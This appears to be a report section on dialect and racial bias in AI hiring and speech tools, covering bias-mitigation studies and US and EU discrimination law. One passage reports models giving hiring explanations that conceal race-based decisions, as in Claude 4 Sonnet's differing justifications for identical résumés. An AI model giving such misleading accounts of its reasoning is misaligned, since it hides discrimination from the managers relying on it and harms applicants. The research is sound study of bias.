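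The same study also shows how much a test's design can affect its results. When the models had to choose one of two résumés, they selected minority applicants at 0.39 times the rate of Anglo applicants, which suggested severe discrimination. When Chen and Xiao allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie at least 94% of the time. They consider the 0.39 ratio spurious. But an employer with one vacancy can't accept a tie, so a preference that appears only in forced choices could still keep someone from getting a job.

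### Why dialect is harder to remove

A program can find a name and delete it. Dialect runs through every sentence, so deleting it would mean deleting the answer.

In *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Nagarajan Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash rate interview transcripts from 100 Indian job seekers and 100 in the UK and Ireland. They replaced names and places with placeholders, but the Indian transcripts still got lower scores for hireability and three other qualities. The gap remained after they controlled for vocabulary, sentence length and readability. Putting different Indian names into the Indian transcripts did not change the scores significantly, so hiding the names would have done little for these applicants.

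Indian English may not be the only cause of the gap. The Indian participants were all students aged 18 to 23 from one university, while half of the other participants were 30 or older and may have had more experience to talk about. The researchers also transcribed the interviews with a small version of Whisper, which may have made more mistakes with Indian accents.

One way to hide African American English (AAE) from a model is to translate it into Standard American English (SAE) first. But the translator has to understand AAE, and even the paid workers who translated the paired tweets made mistakes. Even a correct translation replaces the applicant's own words. That might be acceptable for a quick screening decision, but not for a letter in which the applicant wants to sound like themselves.

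### Editing race and gender inside the model

Earlier studies had found that a simple instruction not to discriminate could remove racial and gender bias from a model's hiring decisions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether this still worked when the prompt looked more like a real employer's. They took real résumés from information technology workers, changed only the names and pronouns, and asked models whether to interview each person. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder of the law to several paragraphs on fairness.

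With short prompts, the racial gap in interview rates was below 2 percentage points in all four open models. The researchers then added the employer's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, the gap in Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11 points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across the main tests, interview rates differed by up to 12 points, and the models consistently favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men.

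The gaps stayed about the same when Karvonen and Marks edited Meta's description to remove remarks about diversity, which might have encouraged this preference. The gaps also appeared with a description of another company, Palantir.

Asking the three commercial models for a brief explanation before their answer removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of applicants. The explanations never mentioned race or gender. In one case, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a résumé under the name Tamika Williams and rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker. It described Williams's skills from government work as transferable but counted Baker's government and military experience against him. A manager who read only one of these explanations would have no reason to suspect bias.

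Since the instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks edited the models' activations. They first ran each model on a separate set of artificial texts about Black and white people and averaged its activations for each group. The difference between the two averages gives a direction associated with race. They calculated another for gender in the same way. While the model reads a résumé, the program changes its activations at every layer and every token:

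new activations = old activations − (p − m) × direction

Here, p is how far the activations lie along the direction, and m is the midpoint between the two groups. Suppose texts about Black people average 2 on this scale and texts about white people average 6. The program moves every résumé to 4 and leaves the rest of the activations unchanged.

The edit reduced the gaps to less than one point in most cases and less than 2.5 in all of them. It also worked on résumés without names in which the only clue was an alumni group. Before the edit, the models favoured applicants linked to the historically Black Howard University and Morehouse College over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. This is good evidence that the edit does more than hide particular names, because the directions came from unrelated texts.

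The edit had side effects, especially in Gemma 3 12B. That model lost 3.7 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, while Gemma 3 27B lost 1.1 and Gemma 2 27B and Mistral Small each lost less than half a point. In the realistic hiring test, the share of applicants Gemma 3 12B would interview rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias. But the two groups were equally large and the gap between them was at most 12 points, so raising the lower group to the level of the higher one would add at most six points to the average. The edit seems to have made this model more lenient as well as more even-handed.

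An employer who can use a commercial model only over the internet cannot edit its activations, so the developer would have to. The study also covered only two races and two genders, and *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) warns that reducing one bias can make others worse.

Karvonen and Marks did not test dialect. The result for colleges is encouraging, but Tonneau and colleagues found that names and AAE changed models' answers in rather different ways. If a model associates AAE directly with low intelligence, without first inferring that the writer is Black, an edit that removes race may not remove the penalty.

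### Training a model to rate both dialects equally

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* tested remedies for dialect bias, using Llama 3.1 8B and the paired tweets. One was to tell the model that the same meaning can be expressed in different dialects and that dialect should not influence its ratings. The paper is inconsistent about how well this worked. The main text reports less bias when the model rated two tweets together, while the captions in the appendix describe small and mixed changes. The researchers considered the instruction unreliable because the results varied with its wording and from run to run.

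The other remedy was counterfactual fairness fine-tuning, which trains the model to give both versions of a tweet the same ratings. The researchers took the ratings Llama had given each SAE version on its own and used them as the correct answers for both versions. If Llama had given an SAE tweet 4 for articulation and the AAE version 2, the target for both would be 4. They chose the SAE ratings because these were less negative, and stressed that they do not regard SAE as the norm. They trained on 80% of the pairs, using a common technique called LoRA that adjusts only a small set of numbers added to the model.

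According to the detailed results, the gaps between the dialects changed as follows:

| Condition | Traits with a smaller gap | Traits with a larger gap |
|---|---|---|
| Single tweets | incoherence, unsophistication, laziness | intelligence, determination, articulation, sophistication, aggression, rudeness |
| Paired tweets | determination, sophistication, aggression, rudeness | intelligence, articulation, calmness, politeness, stupidity, incoherence, unsophistication, laziness |

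No trait improved in both conditions. The paper is also inconsistent about which traits improved. Its introduction lists intelligence, calmness, politeness, sophistication and articulation, but the caption of its first figure and its detailed results each give a different list. The improvements for incoherence and unsophistication are the most credible, since they appear in both the caption and the detailed results.

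The gains did not carry over to pairs, probably because the target ratings came from single tweets. The model learned how to rate one tweet at a time, but not to ignore the differences between two versions presented together. Training it on pairs would test this explanation.

Even the results for single tweets are uncertain. Before the training, Llama refused to rate about 40% of the tweets. Afterwards it refused only 5.5% of the AAE tweets and 2.9% of the SAE ones, so the average ratings before and after training cover different sets of tweets. Equal ratings are also only a minimum requirement, because a model that gave every tweet a 3 would treat the dialects identically but be useless.

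### Steering a model towards AAE

A model that continues or edits someone's writing can replace their dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models for this, using 17,479 AAE tweets from Blodgett and colleagues' collection and SAE translations by Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers cut each tweet in two, showed the models the first part and had them choose between an AAE and an SAE ending. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five models preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". Across all the tweets, four of the six models chose SAE endings more often than AAE ones after an AAE beginning.

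These percentages depend on where the tweets are cut. Phi-4 chose AAE endings 40.1% of the time when the researchers cut the tweets at a break in meaning, and 60.1% when they cut them in the middle. A model may reject an ending taken from the other version of a tweet because it repeats or omits words at the join. The researchers therefore trusted the probabilities of the endings more, and these favoured SAE overall in all six models wherever they made the cut. The preference was strongest in tweets with constructions such as "ain't nobody".

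One remedy was activation steering, which needs no training. Researchers ran each model on the beginnings of 7,000 pairs of tweets, each pair with one version in African American English (AAE) and one in Standard American English (SAE). They subtracted the model's activations for the SAE version from those for the AAE version. The average difference at each layer gives that layer's direction from SAE to AAE.

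They then looked for the layers where this direction would help most. In 1,200 sentences, they added random noise to the model's input at the words that marked the dialect, then restored the original activations in one layer at a time. If restoring a layer made the AAE ending more probable relative to the SAE one, they concluded that it helped the model keep to the dialect. They selected the four layers with the largest effect.

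While the model writes, the program changes the activations in each of these layers:

new activations = old activations + β × w × direction

The direction has a length of 1, β sets the overall strength, and w is the layer's share of the four layers' combined effect. If the effects were in the ratio 4:3:2:1, the weights would be 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With a β of 0.6, the program would add 0.24 times the direction in the first layer and 0.06 times in the last. Karvonen and Marks's edit moves every text to the same midpoint, whereas steering pushes every text towards AAE, including texts in SAE.

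The researchers compared steering with LoRA fine-tuning and with a prompt that contained four solved examples. The table shows how often each model chose the AAE ending after an AAE beginning:

| Model | Unchanged (%) | Prompt with examples (%) | Fine-tuning (%) | Steering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 39.3 | 44.8 | 45.1 | 58.3 |
| Phi-3 | 32.6 | 42.5 | 42.7 | 56.9 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 29.5 | 36.3 | 41.6 | 50.1 |
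| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 43.8 | 51.6 | 50.9 | 66.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 42.9 | 48.4 | 51.8 | 61.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.3 | 48.1 | 53.7 | 65.4 |

Steering beat fine-tuning by 8 to 15 points in every model. The comparison is fair because all the methods were tested on the same tweets, but the starting figures are puzzling. In the first test, Gemma 3 chose AAE endings 63.4% of the time, more than it did here even with steering. According to the paper, the two tests used different sets of tweets, but large samples from the same collection should not differ this much.

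Three AAE speakers on the research team also did a blind comparison of endings that the models had written with and without steering. They thought the steered ending matched the dialect better in 73.0% of cases and the unsteered one in 9.8%. They found the AAE exaggerated in 35.2% of the unsteered endings and only 5.1% of the steered ones.

The side effects were mostly small. SAE text became less than 5% harder to predict for five of the models, but 19.4% harder for Phi-3. Scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics changed by no more than 2.5 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Too much steering did damage, however. At the highest strength, Phi-4 chose the SAE ending after an SAE beginning only 68.1% of the time, down from 89.1%.

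These tests mainly measured whether a model writes AAE, not whether it treats AAE speakers fairly. The test closest to measuring fair treatment checked whether a model classifies both versions of a tweet as equally positive or negative. With steering, Phi-4 gave the two versions the same label in 86% of cases, up from 74%. None of the tests checked whether steering makes a model less likely to call AAE speakers lazy or to recommend them for worse jobs.

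### More recordings or different accents

The most direct way to improve speech recognition is to train systems on more of the speech they transcribe poorly. In 2025 Google and Howard University announced a collection of about 600 hours of AAE speech from 32 US states. Howard, a historically Black university, owns the recordings and controls their licensing, so it can influence how companies use them.

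The size of a collection of recordings does not show how much it improves recognition. To measure that, developers would have to train the same system with and without the collection and compare its word error rate (WER) for AAE speakers who are not in the recordings. Mojarad and Tang reduced errors by 35% by adding a language model, but this probably overstates the improvement to expect on new recordings, because they had trained the model partly on their test interviews.

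Another approach changes the speaker's voice instead of the system. Sanas, an American company, sells software that alters call-centre workers' accents during a call. Workers may reasonably want it, since it could spare them from repeating themselves, from abuse by callers and from weeks of accent training.

The objection to accent-changing software is that it makes the speaker solve a problem that lies partly with the listener. Flores and Rosa make a similar objection to telling pupils to switch to Standard American English. If an employer makes the software compulsory, workers lose the choice, and customers have even less reason to get used to other accents.

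It is also uncertain how much the software improves customers' opinions. In Kadoma and colleagues' experiment, speakers gained more from accurate subtitles than from an American accent, though the change of accent was slight. Changing the accent does not change the grammar, so a listener who misunderstands "he be workin' late" would still misunderstand it.

### Reporting results by dialect

An overall average can hide how a remedy affects a small group. In an invented example, 5% of the words a system transcribes come from AAE speakers, and its WER is 20% for them and 5% for everyone else, for an average of 5.75%. If a new version has a WER of 30% for AAE speakers and 4% for everyone else, the average falls to 5.3%. The developer could announce an improvement even though the system had become much worse for AAE speakers.

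Separate figures for each dialect would reveal this. A single figure for AAE can also hide regional differences, such as those between Black speakers in Rochester and Princeville. Developers also need to test a remedy the way people will use the model. Fine-tuning that helps with single tweets may not help an employer who compares applicants, and an instruction that works in a short prompt may fail once the prompt describes a real company.

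AAE speakers can notice problems that these figures don't show, such as an exaggerated imitation of their dialect. They also differ among themselves. The three who judged the steered endings came from the West Coast and the Northeast or Mid-Atlantic, and the researchers want to add speakers from the South.

Cunningham and colleagues reviewed 44 papers on speech recognition. Of these, 31 came from machine learning and language processing, 11 from research on how people use computers and two from linguistics. Technical remedies are becoming more common, but the reviewers found little work that gives the people affected a say in how companies collect speech and design their systems.

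AAE speakers' views matter because a technical measure cannot show which outcome they want. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites research in which Black users found it hurtful when software corrected their dialect, and wanted to choose when a model uses AAE. In another study, AAE speakers trusted a chatbot less when it answered in AAE. Someone may want a model to keep their dialect when it finishes their message but to use SAE when it answers a question about their taxes. A developer who steered every reply towards AAE would remove that choice, as developers whose models always switch to SAE do now.

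## What the law forbids

Employment law in the United States and the EU forbids racial discrimination but does not list dialect as a protected trait. If a program marks down an applicant for speaking African American English (AAE), the applicant therefore has to link the lower mark to race or another protected trait. The difficulty of doing this varies by country and, within the United States, by state.

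### Intent and unequal effects in American law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An applicant who claims disparate treatment argues that the employer treated them worse because of one of these traits. An applicant can also claim disparate impact, arguing that a neutral-looking rule harmed one group more than others without sufficient justification.

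If an employer bought a program because it marks down AAE, intending to keep Black applicants out, that would be disparate treatment, even if the program never recorded anyone's race. A disparate treatment claim would probably fail if nobody intended to exclude Black applicants. Knowing about the harm is not enough, as the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) explains. A language model that has learned from its training data to associate AAE with laziness may harm applicants without anyone intending it.

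A disparate impact claim fits these cases better. The Supreme Court recognised such claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, and Congress wrote them into Title VII in 1991. The applicant must identify a specific practice and show that it causes a significant disparity between groups. The employer must then prove that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer proves this, the applicant can win by showing that the employer refused an equally useful alternative that does less harm.

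The comparison is between races, not dialects, so it can hide a severe penalty for speakers of one dialect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program passes 50% of applicants who speak Standard American English (SAE) and 25% of those who speak AAE. If 30% of Black applicants and 1% of white applicants speak AAE, the program passes 42.5% of Black applicants and 49.75% of white ones. AAE speakers are half as likely to pass as SAE speakers, but the Black pass rate is still 85% of the white one. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rough guide that federal agencies adopted in 1978, only a ratio below 80% suggests a problem. Courts also consider statistical significance. With 1,000 applicants of each race, chance would rarely produce a gap this large, but with 100 of each, it easily could.

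### Accent, dialect and national origin

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal regulator, has traditionally treated accent as part of national origin. In 2016 it advised that an employer may reject someone for an accent only if the job requires effective spoken English and the accent materially interferes with it.

Courts apply a similar test, but employers can win. Manuel Fragante, who came from the Philippines, scored highest of more than 700 people on a written test for a clerk's job at Honolulu's motor vehicle office. The city rejected him because of his accent. In 1989 a federal appeals court ruled for the city because the clerk would have to talk to the public constantly. It also urged judges to look very closely at cases where an employer gives accent as the reason for a rejection, since accent and national origin are often hard to separate.

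Discrimination against AAE speakers fits better under race than under national origin, because most speakers are Americans whose families have lived in the country for generations. In a 2006 compliance manual, the EEOC wrote that rejecting someone for a "Black accent" violates Title VII unless their manner of speech materially interferes with the job.

That manual does not bind the courts, some of which protect only traits that people cannot change. In *EEOC v. Catastrophe Management Solutions* (2016), a federal appeals court let an employer withdraw a job offer from a Black woman who would not cut off her dreadlocks. The court reasoned that people can change a hairstyle, even one associated with their race. An employer could make the same argument about an AAE speaker who can switch to SAE. But the case concerned disparate treatment, so it does not rule out a disparate impact claim.

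### Changes in federal enforcement

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible and directs federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing it. In a letter to the EEOC's chair, the Democratic congressman Bobby Scott (2026) objected that the commission was closing disparate impact complaints because of the order.

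In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion challenging the constitutionality of the EEOC's long-standing interpretation of disparate impact, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). In December the EEOC approved a final rule rescinding the federal guidelines on employee selection, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). These guidelines contain the four-fifths rule. The commission also voted 2–1 that year to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex every year, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026).

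Title VII is still in force. The law firm Ogletree Deakins points out that private plaintiffs and state agencies can enforce its disparate impact rules, and that employers lose a protection too, because the guidelines had given them a recognised way to show that a test was valid. But applicants can expect less help from the federal government in bringing a case and finding the data for it.

### Illinois, California and Colorado

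Since January 1, 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against applicants or workers by race or another protected trait. Employers must also tell applicants and workers when they use AI for decisions about them. The law bans using zip codes as a proxy for race but does not mention dialect, so a speaker of African American English would have to rely on the general ban on discriminatory effects. Under an older Illinois law, employers that analyse video interviews with AI must explain beforehand how the AI works and get the applicant's consent.

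California's rules come closer to covering dialect. Regulations in force since October 2025 apply the state's discrimination law to automated hiring tools, require employers to keep related records for four years, and warn that software that analyses tone of voice may discriminate by race or national origin. They define a proxy as a characteristic closely correlated with a protected trait. California also forbids discrimination based on accent unless the employer proves that the accent materially interferes with the job. This rule is part of the regulations on national origin, so it is uncertain whether it protects AAE speakers.

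Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that would have required developers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI. Legislators postponed it and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect on January 1, 2027. The new law focuses on notifying people, explaining unfavourable decisions and giving people a chance for human review. Until it takes effect, applicants in Colorado have to rely on ordinary discrimination law.

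### *Mobley v. Workday*

The plaintiffs in the most closely watched American case on AI hiring tools allege that the tools screen applicants by race, age, disability and, since a later amendment, sex. Dialect is not known to be the mechanism. The tools mainly match applications with job requirements, and résumés contain little dialect.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says that since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use its software and had been rejected every time. One job had the same requirements as the work he was already doing for that company as a contractor. He applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. His résumé mentions Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which he argues could have revealed his race.

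Workday denies wrongdoing and told Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". This would be a good answer to a claim of intentional discrimination but is a weaker one to a disparate impact claim, because a neutral criterion can still harm one group more than another.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley amend it. In July 2024 she allowed the disparate impact claims to go ahead. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday wanted its tools to discriminate.

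The July 2024 ruling matters most because it found that a software company can be liable at all. Title VII covers an employer's agents, and Lin held that Workday could be one if its customers had left it to the software to reject applicants. A company that sells a spreadsheet program would not be liable if an employer used the program to filter out older applicants, because the spreadsheet plays no part in the decision. During the hearing, Lin raised the hypothetical case of a vendor that secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. She reasoned that if vendors could not be liable as agents, nobody would be liable for that intentional discrimination, because the employers would not know about it.

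Lin also found it plausible that the software could perceive Mobley's race from information such as his college. An applicant whose dialect suggests their race could make a similar argument. But Lin did not find that the software had perceived anyone's race, because at this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true.

In May 2025 she allowed the age claims to proceed provisionally as a collective action, which other applicants over 40 can choose to join. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the group also includes people whom employers screened with HiredScore, a product Workday acquired later. Three more plaintiffs then joined Mobley and added claims of sex discrimination and claims under California law. These are the main rulings of 2026:

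| Date | Ruling |
|---|---|
| March 6 | Job applicants can bring disparate impact claims for age discrimination. Lin dismissed the California claims and one plaintiff's disability claim but allowed amendments. |
| May 29 | Workday need not hand over its bias tests or its customers' data on applicants, but must hand over reports on its own workforce. |
| June 22 | The amended California claims and disability claim can go ahead. Lin dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the plaintiff had no permission to add it. |
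| By July 6 | Workday cannot appeal early against the ruling on age claims. |

In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing considers the March ruling a minor step because the plaintiffs could fix most of the dismissed claims. They did, and in June Lin let the amended claims go ahead. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Lin accepted that California law could apply to applicants elsewhere because Workday allegedly runs the tools from its California headquarters. She also let a plaintiff argue that the software infers illness from proxies such as medical leave. The July decision appears in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

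On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone affected. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that, by the plaintiffs' figures, Workday's recruiting software handled more than 356 million applications and more than 27 million job offers in 2024. That is about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had the same chance, about one in 2,700 people who sent 100 applications would get no offers. Chances vary widely between people and jobs, so Mobley's record is a reason to suspect discrimination but doesn't prove it.

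Workday opposed the request on November 10 and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that two companies built the three tools, that each customer configures them, and that recruiters decide whom to reject. Workday also says that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined, and that the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation.

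Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the tools and nearly 500 that had not. This is a fair challenge, because the tools cannot have caused rejections where they were switched off. But most applications fail with or without the tools, so only a comparison of rejection rates for similar applicants at the two groups of employers could show whether the tools made a difference.

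Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

### What the EU's AI Act bans

The EU's AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, bans systems that categorise individuals by their biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban has applied since February 2, 2025. Biometric data comes from the technical processing of people's physical or behavioural characteristics, which can include their voice. The list of forbidden inferences does not include dialect or nationality.

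| What the software does | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| Infers race from a voice recording | Yes, with narrow exceptions |
| Identifies a dialect from a voice recording | No, unless it uses the dialect to infer race |
| Infers nationality from a voice recording | Probably not |
| Infers race from a letter or chat message | Probably not, because ordinary text is not biometric data |

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, software that infers emotions from written text does not use biometric data, and the same reasoning should apply to software that infers race. The ban prohibits an employer from using software to guess an applicant's race from the sound of a recorded interview, but it probably does not cover guesses made from the transcript.

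The Act makes an exception for labelling lawfully obtained biometric datasets. A developer can therefore label recordings by race to check whether a speech recogniser makes more errors with Black speakers.

Systems outside the ban can still be classed as "high-risk", which brings stricter duties. High-risk systems include software that filters job applications, evaluates candidates or helps authorities examine asylum applications. Developers must check training data for bias, document how the system works, state its accuracy and make human oversight possible. Organisations that use these systems must tell the people affected, who can also ask for an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027.

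### Data protection and equality law in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to text as well as voice. It forbids processing data that reveals racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this protection extends to sensitive information that someone can deduce from other data. In 2023 it added that the information need not be correct. An employer that stores "probably Black" in an applicant's file would therefore need an exception even if the guess was wrong. Consent is a doubtful basis in hiring, since applicants may feel unable to refuse.

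It is less clear whether a recording counts as sensitive just because someone could infer the speaker's ethnic origin from it. If it did, almost every recorded interview would fall under the strict rules.

The GDPR also restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have serious effects. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be such a decision if another company relies heavily on the result. The rule might therefore still apply when an employer has a recruiter approve whatever the program recommends.

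The EU's Racial Equality Directive forbids direct and indirect discrimination by racial or ethnic origin in employment. These broadly correspond to disparate treatment and disparate impact. The directive may give little protection to speakers of German dialects. A woman sued after her rejected job application came back marked with a minus sign and the word "Ossi", a nickname for East Germans, but a labour court in Stuttgart ruled in 2010 that East Germans are not an ethnic group. A company that marked down Bavarian or Saxon speakers could probably argue that they are not an ethnic group either.

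### The legal position of DIAS

Section 16 of Germany's Asylum Act allows the asylum office, BAMF, to record people's speech to determine their country or region of origin. This is the legal basis for DIAS, BAMF's program for identifying asylum seekers' dialects. The AI Act's ban on inferring race probably does not apply, because DIAS estimates dialect and officials use the result to check a person's stated origin.

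DIAS seems to be high-risk, since it helps officials examine asylum applications and judge whether applicants' statements are reliable. BAMF might invoke an exemption for software that only does preparatory work, but the exemption does not cover profiling (the automated evaluation of personal characteristics). Estimating someone's origin from their speech probably counts as profiling.

Even then, the duties may not apply to DIAS, which BAMF has used since 2017, for years. The AI Act gives public authorities until August 2, 2030, to make older high-risk systems comply, unless the systems' design changes significantly before then. Authorities will also register high-risk asylum systems in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see.

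For now, applicants have to rely mainly on data protection law and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Verfassungsblog raises concerns under three Charter rights. Old or poor training data may make the processing of personal data unfair. People from border regions, speakers of minority dialects and people with speech disabilities may face more errors, which could be discrimination. Applicants also have too little information to challenge a result effectively.

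These objections are plausible, but no court has tested them. BAMF's own figures lend some weight to the discrimination claim. In early 2022, the reports failed to support Yemeni and Sudanese applicants far more often than Moroccans. The Charter also prohibits discrimination based on language. The Racial Equality Directive is less useful here because it does not cover differences of treatment based on nationality or the rules on entry and residence.

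The SCHUFA ruling might help an applicant who could show that an official relied heavily on the report. Such reliance would be hard to prove or disprove, because BAMF cannot say how much weight its officials give to DIAS.

### What an affected person would have to prove

An American applicant first has to find out that software judged her, which can be difficult because employers seldom explain their decisions in rejection emails. The use of software may also be disputed. In the complaint over an interview on HireVue's platform, the company denies that its AI assessment was used. An applicant usually has only 180 or 300 days, depending on the state, to complain to the EEOC.

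For a disparate impact claim over AAE, she would need to identify the tool and show that it rejected Black applicants at a higher rate. Giving the tool the same answers in AAE and SAE could show that it penalises the dialect. She would also need to show how many Black and white applicants used AAE, and that the lower marks led to rejections.

*Mobley* shows how hard such evidence is to get. The court let Workday withhold its bias tests because the company's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. It also found that Workday did not control its customers' data on applicants, although some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for it. In *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood advise companies to run bias tests under the direction of lawyers so that the tests stay confidential. An employer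 may therefore know that its software marks down AAE while the applicants who sue it cannot find out.

An applicant in the EU can ask for the personal data an employer holds about her and, if the decision was automated, for a meaningful explanation of the logic involved. If she establishes facts that suggest racial discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. But she has to find those facts herself. A German company twice rejected Galina Meister, a Russian-born software developer, without an interview. In 2012 the Court of Justice held that she had no right to know whether the company had hired someone else or why, although a court could count the company's refusal to tell her as evidence of discrimination.

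An asylum seeker does not have to prove that DIAS is biased. It may be enough to show that the result is wrong or consistent with their account, for example with a linguist's opinion or evidence that they lived in another country for years. To do this, they need to see the report in their file and understand what its percentages mean.
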